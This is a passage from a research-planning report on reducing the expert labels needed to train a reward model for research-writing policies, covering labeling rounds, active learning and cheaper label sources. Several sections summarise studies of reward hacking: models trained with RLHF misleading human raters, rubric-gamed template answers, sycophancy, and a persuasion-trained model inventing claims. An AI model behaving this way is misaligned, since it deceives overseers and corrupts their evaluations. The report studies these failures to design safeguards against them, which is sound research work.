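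Restarting the policy from its original state in every round was the safest choice. Policies that carried on from the previous round often failed to recover from earlier overoptimisation, and their average true reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Restarting takes computing time but no expert time. These results come from simulations with a policy of about 400 million parameters, so for research models "three rounds" is a planning assumption with some support.

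### Splitting a budget over three to five rounds

In a hypothetical budget of 6,000 training comparisons, with a separate test set, the first round gets 3,000 to exceed the 2,000 minimum with some margin for noise. The later rounds share the remaining 3,000. Every reward model trains on all the labels collected so far.

| Plan | First round | Each later round | Factor ln k in the gain from rounds | Margin of error on the old model's accuracy |
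| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 rounds | 3,000 | 1,500 | 1.10 | ±2.3 points |
| 4 rounds | 3,000 | 1,000 | 1.39 | ±2.8 points |
| 5 rounds | 3,000 | 750 | 1.61 | ±3.3 points |

The last column depends on whether developers test the old reward model on new labels before adding them to the training data. Testing first lets them use the same expert hours both to measure how far the old model has fallen behind and to help train its replacement. The margins assume independent pairs and an accuracy of 70%.

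Going from one round to three adds 1.10 to the factor, but going from three to five adds only 0.51. The five-round plan also needs the experts to come back four times. A sensible compromise is to plan for four rounds and commit to three, holding back the last 1,000 comparisons until there is evidence that the policy needs them. Updating the reward model continuously would extend the same logic to even smaller batches.

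In the formula for expert hours, the multiplier for rounds is two in all three plans, on the assumption that their later rounds are small. The multiplier was four in Wolf and colleagues' simulation, and the four batches of labels on Reddit summaries totaled six times the first batch. Two to six is a fair range, and a policy that writes more varied work probably needs a multiplier in the upper half of that range.

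### Errors that more labels cannot repair

Further rounds of labels help when the reward model has misjudged what experts prefer, but not when most experts make the same mistake. Suppose a proposal has a confounded experiment that makes it look more convincing, and 70% of experts miss the flaw and prefer it to a sound proposal. A single label is then correct 30% of the time, the majority of 11 labels about 8% of the time, and the majority of 101 almost never. Errors average out under the noise formula only because it assumes that each expert is right more often than not.

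Gao and colleagues say the main thing their experiment leaves out is this gap between the labels and what people actually want. Their example is a robot hand in Christiano and colleagues' early work, which learned to fool labelers by looking, from the camera's angle, as if it were grasping a ball. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarizes work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that people judging Anthropic's chatbot answers tended to prefer those that matched the user's beliefs, and that training on such preferences sometimes reduced truthfulness. The probability ratings in Bao, Wu and colleagues' survey favored hypotheses like the scientist's own, so a policy trained on them could similarly learn to repeat researchers' ideas back to them.

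A policy might also get better at persuading raters. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, then paid people to judge whether each output was correct, allowing three minutes for an answer and ten for a program. Training raised the approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points, although the outputs were hardly more often correct. The share of wrong outputs that the judges approved rose from 30% to 48% for programs and from 47% to 70% on one version of the story task. Some wrong programs passed every test that the judges wrote.

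The evidence for this is weaker than it looked. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the original training code had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model never saw the story, so it could only reward arguments for sounding good. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full text and used a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the gap between reward and correctness disappeared. They retested one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. They also accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

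In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, the original team replied that they had left out the story deliberately, because real judges rarely have time to check a long source. That defense is weak for a chatbot developer, who can give the reward model the source text. It is stronger for research, where experts who spend six minutes on a proposal, or who read a write-up without the code and data, are in much the same position as a judge without the story. The corrected experiment still suggests that giving the reward model enough information to check the work removes much of the incentive to mislead.

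In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3 were better than people with a financial incentive at steering participants to wrong answers. Neither model had trained on those participants' approval, so a policy may not need to learn persuasion from its raters. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) trained a model to persuade and found that it made up claims. As training went on, the model got worse at recognizing these claims as false when asked about them later. Asking the policy which claims it made up is therefore no substitute for having someone check them.

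Such errors do the most harm where results take years to check. A wrong program fails when somebody runs it, and a bad summary is easy to compare with its source. But nobody can yet test whether an oversight method works on systems far more capable than today's, and a research agenda may take years to prove fruitless. If a round of labeling takes three months and results take three years, the policy will go through twelve rounds before the first outcome arrives, and until then only the experts who might share the blind spot can correct it.

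### Rubric Dropout

AI judges have the same problem as reward models. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) show this in *Rubric Dropout*, which Scale AI's research site, Scale Labs, presented in September 2026. They trained small language models with rubrics, which are written lists of criteria. A cheap AI judge, GPT-4o mini, checked each answer against its rubric, and the reward was the share of criteria met. Every 20 training steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs 20 times as much, graded the models' answers to a separate set of questions.

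On medical questions, the strong and cheap judges' scores rose together at first. The strong judge's score then peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and declined, while the cheap judge's score climbed to 72%. On questions about scientific research, the strong judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. Answers late in training were mostly templates of repeated headings and placeholder lists, which met criteria such as "well-organized" but contained little else. A judge with a constant bias could not produce this pattern, because the bias would shift its scores by the same amount at every step.

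Yang and colleagues address this by dropping a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at every step, so that the policy can't rely on any one of them. They score all the answers to a question on the same remaining criteria to keep the scores comparable. Dropping half the criteria raised the strong judge's average score late in training from 50.4% to 57.4% on the science questions and from 28.2% to 30.1% on the medical ones. Dropping similar criteria together helped a little more.

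Dropout slowed the decline but did not prevent it. The science score fell 16 points from its peak with dropout and 21.5 points without it. An ordinary run stopped at its peak would have kept 67.5%, more than dropout retained late in training. Stopping at the right time would therefore have helped more than dropout, but only the expensive judge could show when to stop. Nearly all the results come from single runs, and one AI model, rather than people, judged the "true" quality of the answers.

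*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, another 2026 paper from Scale, found that stronger judges reduced reward hacking but did not remove it when the rubric left out important kinds of failure. Judges with the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The trained model had improved in completeness but declined in factual correctness, relevance and overall quality. The penalties that Gu, Lin and colleagues added to their reward model for ideas also came from an AI judge and could fail in the same way.

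### Signs that a new round is due

A panel of experts can't grade a research policy's work every 20 training steps, but it can compare a few hundred current outputs at intervals. If the reward model predicts these choices less accurately than it predicted choices among earlier outputs, its labels are probably out of date. The drop is easy to miss in a small sample. With 300 pairs at each of two dates, accuracy has to fall by about seven percentage points to be distinguishable from sampling noise.

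Accuracy can also drop because the policy's outputs have become more alike, which makes pairs harder for any reward model to rank. Having two experts label some of the same pairs helps identify the cause. If their agreement has fallen along with the model's accuracy, the pairs have become harder, and a new round of labels will improve the model less than the drop suggests. If their agreement has held steady, the reward model is out of date.

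Comparing the current policy with an earlier version takes fewer labels. If the reward model scores the new policy's proposals two points higher on average, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that experts will prefer them about 88% of the time. If experts choose them in only 60% of blind comparisons, the real difference is closer to 0.4 points, and a hundred comparisons are enough to detect the gap between 88% and 60%. If experts prefer the older version, training has already passed its peak, and the developers should go back to an earlier policy, because Wolf and colleagues' overoptimised policies recovered poorly.

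Some warning signs take no expert time to check. Yang and colleagues' overoptimised policies wrote less varied answers, and on the science questions every answer late in training reached the length limit. The other Scale paper describes a measure, calculated from the policy's own probabilities, that detects when training against a weak judge has stopped helping. A project can use signs like these to decide when to call in the experts.

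These checks all measure against quick expert opinion, so none of them will find a mistake that the experts share. To find one, a project needs to have several experts examine a few current outputs without a time limit and with access to the code and data. Three to five people working this way produced the answer key for Wen and colleagues' story questions. If slow review overturns quick approvals more often from one round to the next, the project should change what experts see and how long they get before it buys another round of labels.

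## Choosing which comparisons to put to experts

Many expert labels only confirm what the reward model already predicts, and active learning tries to avoid collecting them. The developers start with a reward model trained on a small set of labels. The policy then writes several outputs for each of a few hundred requests, which gives a large pool of unlabeled pairs. A selection rule scores every pair, and experts label the highest-scoring ones, which is the only step in each round that takes their time. The developers retrain the reward model before they score a new pool.

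### Which pair teaches the most

Suppose two theories of the experts' taste fit the first labels equally well. In one, experts care mostly about rigor, and in the other, mostly about importance. Each theory predicts how often experts would choose the first proposal of a pair (all numbers invented).

| Pair | If experts favor rigor | If experts favor importance | Expected information from one label |
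| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A strong proposal against a weak one | 95% | 90% | 0.007 bits |
| A rigorous but minor proposal against an important but loose one | 80% | 20% | 0.28 bits |
| Two nearly identical proposals | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |

If an expert chooses the strong proposal in the first pair, the probability of the rigor theory rises from 50% to 51%. If the expert chooses the rigorous proposal in the second pair, it rises from 50% to 80%, and a second expert making the same choice raises it to 94%. One label on the second pair gives as much evidence as about forty on the first. The third pair has the least predictable outcome, but a label on it would not help decide between the theories, because both predict that experts are equally likely to choose either proposal.

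The last column comes from

information = H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction)

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) measures how unpredictable a choice is. The first term is the total uncertainty about the label. The second is the part that would remain even if the developers knew which theory was right, so subtracting it removes pure noise. For the second pair this gives 1 − 0.72 = 0.28.

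A reward model has billions of weights, so developers have to approximate the set of models that fit the labels. One way is to train an ensemble, a group of models that learn from the same labels but start from different random points. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind attached 100 small networks to one reward model, which increased its size by well under 5%. For each pair of answers, they measured how much the 100 predictions varied. One prompt asked whether a remark about getting water from lettuce and berries was positive or negative. The predictions varied least for the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and most for "positive" and "Neutral."

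Another approach looks only at the network's last layer, which turns a list of features x into a score by a weighted sum. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, used the Fisher information, a classical measure of how precisely data determine such weights. Each pair of outputs A and B contributes

p(1 − p) × (x_A − x_B)(x_A − x_B)ᵀ

where p is the predicted chance that experts prefer A. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for an even pair and 0.05 for a pair at 95%, so with equal differences in features the even pair counts five times as much. Two identical proposals contribute nothing, since their features don't differ. The best rule in their tests, called D-optimal design, chooses the batch of pairs whose contributions add up to the matrix with the largest determinant. If two pairs both differ only in rigor, the determinant is zero, because the weight on importance is still unknown.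 Replacing one of them with a pair that differs in importance makes it positive. The rule therefore avoids batches in which every pair teaches the same thing.

Zhao and Jun object that rules that choose the pair with the least precisely estimated score gap can waste labels on pairs whose winner is already clear. Suppose the estimated gap is 2 ± 1.5 for one pair and 0.1 ± 0.5 for another. The first gap is less precisely known, but the same response wins anywhere in its range. Their simple rule subtracts the size of the gap from its margin of error and chooses the pair with the highest result. This gives −0.5 for the first pair and 0.4 for the second, so the expert gets the second.

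The saving can be very large, as in an example the paper constructs with 99 unrelated gaps of size 1 and one of size 0.1. A rule that uses only the margins keeps labeling all the pairs until the hardest one is settled, so it needs labels roughly in proportion to 100 ÷ 0.1² = 10,000. The paper's rule needs about 100 + 1 ÷ 0.1² = 200. But that rule is designed to get every pair right, and a policy loses little when its reward model misorders two proposals of nearly equal quality. The larger gaps therefore probably deserve more weight than the rule gives them when the goal is to train a research policy.

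### Online against offline training

Asghari and colleagues report the largest saving for a full RLHF system. They started with a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma model that had been trained to follow instructions but not on preferences. They had 200,000 training prompts on subjects such as writing, coding, maths and science, and collected at most one choice between two answers per prompt. They compared four ways of using these choices.

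- Offline RLHF collects all the choices on answers from the starting policy, fits one reward model and then trains the policy.
- Periodic RLHF stops after every 400 batches of 64 choices (25,600 choices), retrains the reward model and the policy from scratch on everything collected so far, and collects the next choices on the new policy's answers.
- Online RLHF adjusts both models a little after every batch of 64. The policy writes sixteen answers per prompt, and the choice is between two of them picked at random.
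- Information-directed exploration works like online RLHF, but out of the 120 possible pairs among the sixteen answers it picks the one on which the 100 small networks vary most.

Earlier online methods tended to improve for a while and then collapse. The policy learns from a signal equal to the predicted chance that an answer beats its rival, minus one half. Asghari and colleagues found that adding a small positive constant to this signal prevented the collapse. They also tried training the policy directly on the choices, without a reward model, but could not make this approach competitive.

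Information-directed exploration needed fewer than 20,000 choices to reach the win rate that offline RLHF reached with 200,000. Both win rates are against the starting policy on 1,000 new prompts.

All of these choices were simulated by a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It scored both answers and picked a winner at random with the Bradley-Terry probability. It also computed the win rates. This is a reasonable way to compare algorithms, because the simulated preferences were probably too complex for a 9-billion-parameter model to match, and choices between closely scored answers were noisy, as they would be with people. But all the choices came from one fixed scoring model, whereas each expert on a panel has their own preferences.

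### The 1,000-fold projection

Asghari and colleagues also project that their method with a million choices would match offline RLHF with a billion. They obtained this 1,000-fold saving by fitting a curve to each method's results,

win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n ÷ a)^(−b)

where n is the number of choices and the constants a and b differ between methods. Extending the offline curve to a billion choices takes it 5,000 times past the end of the data. The projection also assumes that the win rate keeps rising toward 100%, although a 9-billion-parameter policy may reach its limits first.

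For expert labels, the lower end of the curve matters more. With curves of this form, the saving grows as a power of n. If it is tenfold at 20,000 choices and 1,000-fold at a million, the power is 1.18. The same formula gives a saving of 4.4-fold at 10,000 choices, 2.4-fold at 6,000 (the training budget used as an example for repeated rounds), and none just below 3,000. This is a rough extrapolation from two rounded figures, and the curve may fit badly with so few choices, but it suggests that a project with a few thousand expert labels should not expect a tenfold saving.

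The tenfold figure also needs discounting because part of the gain comes from labeling the policy's newest answers, which the formula for expert hours already covers in its term for repeated rounds. Selection should get credit only for its saving over periodic RLHF. That saving must be smaller than tenfold, because periodic RLHF did much better than offline RLHF in the same experiment.

### Savings in other experiments

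Asghari and colleagues report that earlier work on active selection achieved gains of two to five times on narrower sets of prompts. Other recent studies also find that selection can help, but they differ on which pairs to select.

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, had 30 open models answer each prompt and compared rules for choosing one pair of answers to label. An AI judge supplied the labels. They tested each set of labels by fine-tuning a model directly on the preferences and by training a reward model, which they measured on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark.

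In experiments by Melikidze and colleagues, choosing the most uncertain pair of answers led to a smaller gain from fine-tuning than choosing at random (0.016 against 0.046 over the starting model). The two methods did about equally well for the reward model (0.297 against 0.278, where they treat differences below 0.02 as noise). Choosing the pair with the largest plausible gap in quality worked best for the reward model, with a gain of 0.339. The researchers explain that a clear gap gives a cleaner signal than a comparison between two strong answers.

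This seems to contradict Zhao and Jun, whose rule favors close pairs, but the source of the answers may explain the difference. Thirty models of very different strength produce many pairs with a large gap in quality, while a single research policy writes proposals of more similar quality and so would produce fewer such pairs. The judge's labels were also easy to collect, whereas an expert given a clearly unequal pair spends an hour on a preference the model could have predicted.

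Choosing pairs carefully saved more labels for fine-tuning than for training a reward model. For fine-tuning, 5,000 to 10,000 well-chosen pairs beat 60,000 random ones, at least a sixfold saving. For the reward model, which is the relevant case for a research project, it took 40,000 chosen pairs to match the full set, a saving of only 1.5 times. Random selection did well for the reward model, which Melikidze and colleagues take as a sign that reward models need variety more than large gaps between paired responses.

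In *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to check the individual steps of maths solutions. With labels on half of 100,000 solutions, it identified errors as well as a model trained on all of them. The model had 32 output heads, and a solution went to the labeler, again an AI model, only if the heads disagreed by more than a small threshold or their average confidence in some step was below 95%.

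The remaining studies report better results from the same number of labels, but not how many labels selection saved. Shen, Sun and Ton compared eight selection rules on three language models. In each round they drew 500 prompts with ten answers each, which makes 22,500 possible pairs, and selected 125 to 1,000 of them. D-optimal design gave the best and most stable results. Allowing comparisons between answers to different prompts usually improved learning further. In *ActiveDPO*, Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025) measured uncertainty from how each pair would change the policy's weights, and chose 50 pairs per round. Their method beat the alternatives across several models and two datasets, while an older rule based on predicted score gaps did worse than random selection on one model.

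| Study | Who gave the labels | Result of selecting pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asghari and colleagues | A simulator trained on human choices | Over 10 times fewer labels than offline RLHF, with 1,000 times extrapolated |
| Melikidze and colleagues | An AI judge | 1.5 times fewer for a reward model, at least 6 times fewer for fine-tuning |
| Duan and colleagues | An AI judge | 2 times fewer |
| Shen, Sun and Ton | Reward models | Better ranking from the same number |
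| Lin and colleagues | Reward models trained on human choices | Higher reward from the same number |
| Zhao and Jun | People, from stored data | Higher accuracy from the same number |

Zhao and Jun used Anthropic's stored human judgments of chatbot answers. Their rule for choosing comparisons gave higher accuracy than five others on average over 50 runs. D-optimal design did well early and then stalled, while choosing the pairs with a predicted preference closest to 50% started slowly and caught up. When they used the trained models to pick the best of eight answers, their rule's advantage over D-optimal design was small, and some confidence intervals included zero. This is the only study in the table that used labels from people, and it found the smallest effects.

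### What changes when experts give the labels

Asghari and colleagues' method updates after every 64 choices, so 20,000 choices require about 310 updates, and each update has to wait for the previous batch of answers. The run would take more than a year if an expert panel returned a batch every working day, and six years if it returned one a week. Their experiment used simulated answers, which were immediate, so it doesn't show how much of the gain would remain with slower updates.

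Larger batches reduce the waiting but lose some of the benefit of choosing comparisons carefully. Shen, Sun and Ton found that D-optimal design worked better with batches of 125 than with 1,000, although the other rules showed no clear pattern. Zhao and Jun used batches of 50 because labeling delays make it impractical to send one query at a time. Lin and colleagues' method limits the loss by updating its uncertainty estimates after it picks each pair, before anyone labels it, so that the next pick covers something else. A project could use a similar method to send out 100 to 200 pairs at a time, and experts could start on the next batch while the model retrains.

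Selection rules should also account for reading time, which none of these studies counted. In a small illustration by Shen, Sun and Ton, D-optimal design often compared many points with the same one. An expert who compared ten proposals with one reference proposal would read eleven proposals to give ten labels, instead of the twenty needed for ten separate pairs. The saving would depend on how well the expert remembered the reference, and a project would have to vary the reference so that the reward model did not learn its peculiarities.

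Disagreement between experts is a more serious problem, because experts often disagree on the pairs a model is uncertain about. If a panel has a stable 60 to 40 split on a pair, a rule that picks the pairs with predicted preferences closest to 50% would keep sending that pair and others like it to experts. A rule based on ensemble variance would stop choosing them once all the ensemble's members predict 60%, because the variance is then close to zero. This is a strong reason to choose pairs for expert panels by information gain or ensemble variance rather than by closeness to 50%.

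Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, tested three selection rules in simulated robot tasks with 60 comparisons each. They tried each rule with five ways of estimating uncertainty, and only information gain did at least as well as random selection with all five. Most of their labels were synthetic. When they used labels from crowdworkers, none of the methods fitted the labels well, which they attribute to differences between the workers' preferences. Their own method assumes a single annotator.

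Even the better selection rules will probably send experts more close calls than random selection would. Suppose selection lowers agreement from 61% to 57%. By the noise formula, the same result then takes about 1.6 times as many labels, so a twofold saving shrinks to about 1.3-fold. The simulated studies include some of this loss, because close pairs in a Bradley-Terry simulator are noisy too. They leave out the part that comes from experts wanting different things. Lin and colleagues expect selection methods to perform about the same on very noisy data, and find that the methods differ less on larger models. A research reward model is likely to have both noisy labels and a large network.

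Labels selected for one model may also be less useful to the next. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of a small Gemma model on different data and then trained both on each of three preference sets. The set that gave one copy its best win rate gave the other its worst. They conclude that the most useful training data depend on the model. If so, a developer who replaces the base model every few months would be left with labels chosen to fill gaps in a model no longer in use.

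The evidence on whether actively selected labels transfer to other models is mixed. The three sets came from grouping the data by topic, so the experiment shows that models need different data, but not that actively selected labels fail to transfer. Melikidze and colleagues trained their final reward models separately from the model that selected the pairs, and the labels still helped. A cautious project would pick perhaps a third of its pairs at random, both as a general-purpose set for later models and as a baseline for measuring the saving from active selection.

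### A savings factor and a pilot

Before running a pilot, a planner can reasonably assume that choosing comparisons selectively reduces the number needed by a factor of 1.5, with a pessimistic case of 1 and an optimistic case of 2. These assumptions lower the measured savings of 1.5 and 2 with AI labelers to allow for experts' disagreement and delays. A rough extrapolation from Asghari and colleagues' curves gives a factor of 2.4 at 6,000 labels, but that is the saving relative to offline RLHF. A factor of 1.5 reduces 6,000 training comparisons to 4,000 and leaves the test set the same size.

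The first part of a pilot needs no new labels. A developer with stored ratings like those from Gu and colleagues' two researchers can hide them, use a selection rule to choose which request's ratings to reveal next, and compare the resulting reward model with one trained on requests revealed at random. Repeating this over many random splits, as Zhao and Jun did, averages out much of the random variation. Whole requests are the right unit to select, since most of an expert's effort probably goes into reading the literature behind each one. Asghari and colleagues' method selects only among answers to a given prompt, and they leave choosing prompts to future work.

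The second part uses labels the project needs anyway. Suppose the first round has 3,000 comparisons. The experts label 1,000 random pairs, which train a starting model. They then label another 1,000 random pairs and 1,000 that the selection rule picks in ten batches of 100, without knowing which are which. The developers train one model on the starting labels plus the random ones and another on the starting labels plus the selected ones, and test both on the same 1,000 random pairs. The saving is

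savings factor = 2^(gap between the two models ÷ gain from doubling the random labels)

For example, suppose going from 1,000 to 2,000 random labels raises accuracy from 62% to 65%, and a model trained on 2,000 labels that include selected ones reaches 67%. The factor is then 2^(2 ÷ 3), or about 1.6, so matching that model would take about 3,200 random labels.

The result will be imprecise. If the two models disagree on one test pair in five, the 95% interval on a gap of two points runs from about −0.8 to 4.8, which corresponds to a saving factor of 0.8 to 3. Savings are even harder to measure later in training. At the 1.1 points per doubling that Stiennon and colleagues measured, a twofold saving produces a gap of only 1.1 points, which would take about 13,000 test pairs to detect. The live pilot can show that selection is failing badly or working much better than expected, but it can't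 distinguish a factor of 1.5 from 2. Repeating the replay on stored ratings many times is more likely to distinguish them.

The pilot can also check the other assumptions with little extra work. Timing each label will show whether the selected pairs take longer to judge, which would make the saving in expert hours smaller than the saving in labels. Having a second expert label some pairs from both groups will give an early sign of lower agreement, although 100 pairs per group are enough to detect only a drop of about 20 points or more. Training a different base model on each set of labels takes no expert time and will test whether the selected pairs are also useful for that model. If the selected pairs show no advantage in the replay or in the live comparison, the project should go back to random pairs, which are simpler to collect and can train any later model.

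## Getting more training signal from each expert judgment

Every reward model already produces many scores from a few expert labels. For example, a policy that trains for 500 steps on 64 requests at a time, writing eight ideas for each request, needs 256,000 scores. A reward model trained on 2,000 expert labels supplies 128 of them per label. Label amortization goes further by replacing some expert labels with a cheaper source, such as old citation records, a list of criteria or an AI model's own choices. This can save many more expert labels than active learning can, but only if the cheaper source ranks research roughly as experts would.

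### Judgments a field has already made

Citations, peer reviews and journals' decisions record what a field valued, and using them takes no new expert time. A developer can train a reward model on these records first and then adjust it with fewer expert labels.

Citations are the largest source. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, training on citation pairs raised a 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy at picking the more-cited paper from 69.7% to 82.7%. An answer counted as correct only if the model picked the right paper in both presentation orders. The model reached 83.1% on papers from 2025, newer than any in its training data. But OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking got 81.6% on the main test without this training, so large language models have apparently already learned much of what gets a paper cited. That knowledge may help little in judging alignment research, since GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model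 in the same series, scored close to chance on TASTE, the benchmark of AI safety proposals.

*TastyBench*, an early-stage project described on the forum LessWrong, got much worse results with citations. Models had to rank papers by how quickly they gathered citations, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 0.525 even when given the full introduction and methods. Part of the gap may come from the model's age, and part from the choice of papers, because the larger dataset kept only pairs in which one paper had significantly more citations. The text probably matters too, since abstracts usually report results, while *TastyBench* used summaries that left out anything depending on results. Research proposals have no results either, so a reward model for proposals may learn less from citations than the 83% figure suggests.

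Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, object that citations depend partly on prestige and personal networks and aren't available to a reviewer deciding whether an idea deserves attention. They used journals' decisions instead. Management scholars on the team sorted 19 journals into four tiers, and each article was labeled with its journal's tier. The team reduced each article to a short pitch with the research question and its theoretical framing, but no methods, results or names, and trained small language models to predict the tier. They trained the management models on 4,479 pitches. If these came from the same 19 journals, each sorting decision labeled about 236 of them on average.

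The best model named the right tier for 59.2% of 120 new management pitches, compared with 25% for guessing. Eleven leading AI models averaged 31.1%, and a majority vote of journal editors and editorial board members got 41.6%, excluding ties. In the other seven fields, the best model's accuracy ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology.

The model outscored the editors, but that doesn't mean it judges ideas better than they do. An article's tier also depends on methods and results that the pitch left out, and only the model had trained on thousands of labeled examples. It may have learned which topics leading journals favor. Gong and colleagues argue that the model doesn't rely on such surface cues, partly because three different kinds of model did poorly in the same fields, but all three could have learned the same cue. The researchers describe the tier as a proxy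 for a field's evaluation, not a measure of quality.

Peer-review scores have the advantage of covering rejected papers too. In *AlphaResearch*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to predict a paper's average review score from its abstract, using 24,445 submissions to the ICLR conference from 2017 to 2024. The model correctly predicted whether the score was above 5.5 for 72% of 100 submissions from 2025, compared with 65% for three experienced reviewers and 53% for GPT-5. Because the test set was small, the 95% interval for the model's accuracy is 63% to 80%, so it may be no better than the reviewers. The team then used the model to reject weak ideas before using computing time on them. Of the 151 ideas it rejected in one experiment, 108 failed to run as programs, but 43 ran successfully.

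Alignment research has much less material of this kind. It has no set of ranked journals, and many of its results appear on company blogs and forums without formal review. If 2% of the ICLR records were about alignment (an assumed share), a developer would have about 490, less than a quarter of the smallest set Gong and colleagues trained on. Votes on forum posts are easier to find, but they largely measure popularity. A more realistic plan is to pretrain on machine learning as a whole and then fine-tune on alignment labels. Bao and colleagues' results support this, since labels from other sciences helped in chemistry. Fan and colleagues' results are also encouraging, since a prior from past proposals let them fit a researcher's taste with 15 comparisons. But nobody seems to have measured how much pretraining would reduce the number of alignment labels needed.

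### Rubrics taken from finished papers

A rubric lets one expert judgment apply to any number of outputs. Once an expert has decided that a good plan must compare models of equal size, an AI judge can check whether each plan the policy writes does so.

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, used language models instead of people to write the rubrics. For each of 6,872 papers accepted at machine-learning conferences, one model read the paper, described the goal as the researchers had first faced it, and listed 15 features that any good plan would need. Another model kept the best ten. The policy, with 30 billion parameters, saw only the goal and had to write a plan of at most 750 words. A frozen copy of the same model graded the plan using the rubric, so it didn't have to be a better researcher than the policy. The reward was the share of rubric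 items the plan met, minus a penalty for breaking the length limit. An item counted only if the relevant part of the plan also followed seven general rules, such as giving a specific solution and justifying it.

Grading with both paper-specific items and general rules worked better than grading with either alone. In tests with a smaller policy, training with both raised the share of items met from 12% to 30%, as judged by the stronger model Claude Sonnet 4. The share reached only 21% without the paper-specific items and 20% without the general rules. Training the policy to imitate model-written summaries of the papers' own solutions lowered the share to 3%.

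Experts gave no training labels. After training, 25 machine-learning experts compared plans from the original and trained policies on 100 goals, with three experts per goal and 45 minutes per comparison, so all 225 hours went to evaluation. They preferred the trained policy's plan in 70% of comparisons. All three experts preferred the trained policy's plan on 31 goals and the original's on two. If each expert had independently favored the trained plan with 70% probability on every goal, we would expect about 34 and three. The experts therefore seem to have agreed that the policy had improved overall, but hardly at all on which goals it had improved.

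The experts also rated 84% of the rubric items as necessary or better, which supports the items included but doesn't show whether the rubrics missed anything. The trained plans won only 36% of comparisons on feasibility and 44% on clarity of execution. The general rules covered efficiency, but the grader judged it poorly: its efficiency scores kept rising during training, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell. The two models' overall scores also diverged after about 120 training steps, so Goel and colleagues used the policy from step 100.

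Rubrics from finished papers can also favor the paper's own solution. In one example, the goal was to improve the documentation that language models read before using software tools. The rubric required the plan to decide when to stop by comparing successive versions of the documentation, so a plan with a different but equally good stopping rule would lose the point.

The rubrics also take the research goal as given, and Goel and colleagues leave judgments of novelty and value to the human researchers who set it. Some of the disagreement among alignment experts is about which problems matter, so such rubrics could replace many labels on how well a plan is designed but few on whether to carry it out.

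### Good reviews and good rankings

If AI judges ranked research as experts do, they could supply as many labels as a project needed. The strongest recent evidence for AI reviewing comes from *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026). The study used 124 papers that university faculty had sent to rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to review drafts before journal submission. Of the authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their expert review as high or very high quality.

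Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same papers, and GPT-5.5, a model from another company, compared the reviews. The AI reviews scored higher on every criterion, cited no invented sources, and made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate. Former editors of major journals who judged a sample blind also favored the AI reviews. To check whether GPT-5.5 simply preferred AI prose, King and Worthington had the human reviews rewritten in the AI's style. Earlier comparisons had mixed results. One on 119 articles in *BMJ Open* found that human reviewers raised more varied points than ChatGPT, while editors at a cardiology journal rated AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria.

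The evidence on ranking is much weaker. Bao and colleagues' best AI judge picked the scientist's preferred hypothesis 59% to 61% of the time. Under the normal model used earlier for reviewers, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3 between the judge's scores and the scientists' ratings, though the correlation would be somewhat higher on pairs that were less close. The best model on TASTE got 60%. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tests choices in research and engineering on a separate benchmark, where the best model reached 59.7%, counting an answer as right only if the model chose correctly with the options in both orders. Goel and colleagues had three leading AI models vote on their experts' comparisons and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.297, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 perfect agreement. If the choices were evenly split, the models' vote would match the experts about 65% of the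 time.

A model can write excellent reviews and still rank badly. RapidPeer asks reviewers for comprehensive advice on one paper and tells them not to focus on whether it meets a particular standard, so each correct comment makes a review more useful. A ranking, however, depends on how much each problem matters. Suppose proposal A has three minor flaws and proposal B has one that makes its experiment worthless. Accurate reviews would list all four flaws, but a judge that only counted them would prefer B. King and Worthington's result is therefore good evidence that AI can find problems but weak evidence that it can supply preference labels.

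AI reviews might still save labels indirectly. Showing experts a good AI review beside each proposal could prevent some of the disagreements that TASTE's researchers had over misread text or unfamiliar earlier work. If this raised agreement from 57% to 61%, the noise formula implies that it would reduce the labels needed for the same result by a factor of about 1.6. However, experts who have all read the same AI review might agree because they repeat its mistakes. A project could test for this by having some experts label the same pairs without the review.

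AI judges do better when the labels follow an explicit rubric. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared reward models and AI judges on 160 pairs of long research reports. Seven large language models picked the better report 75% to 92% of the time, while the best conventional reward model did so 68% of the time. None of the reward models had been trained on research reports, so the result is little evidence of how well one trained on expert labels would do.

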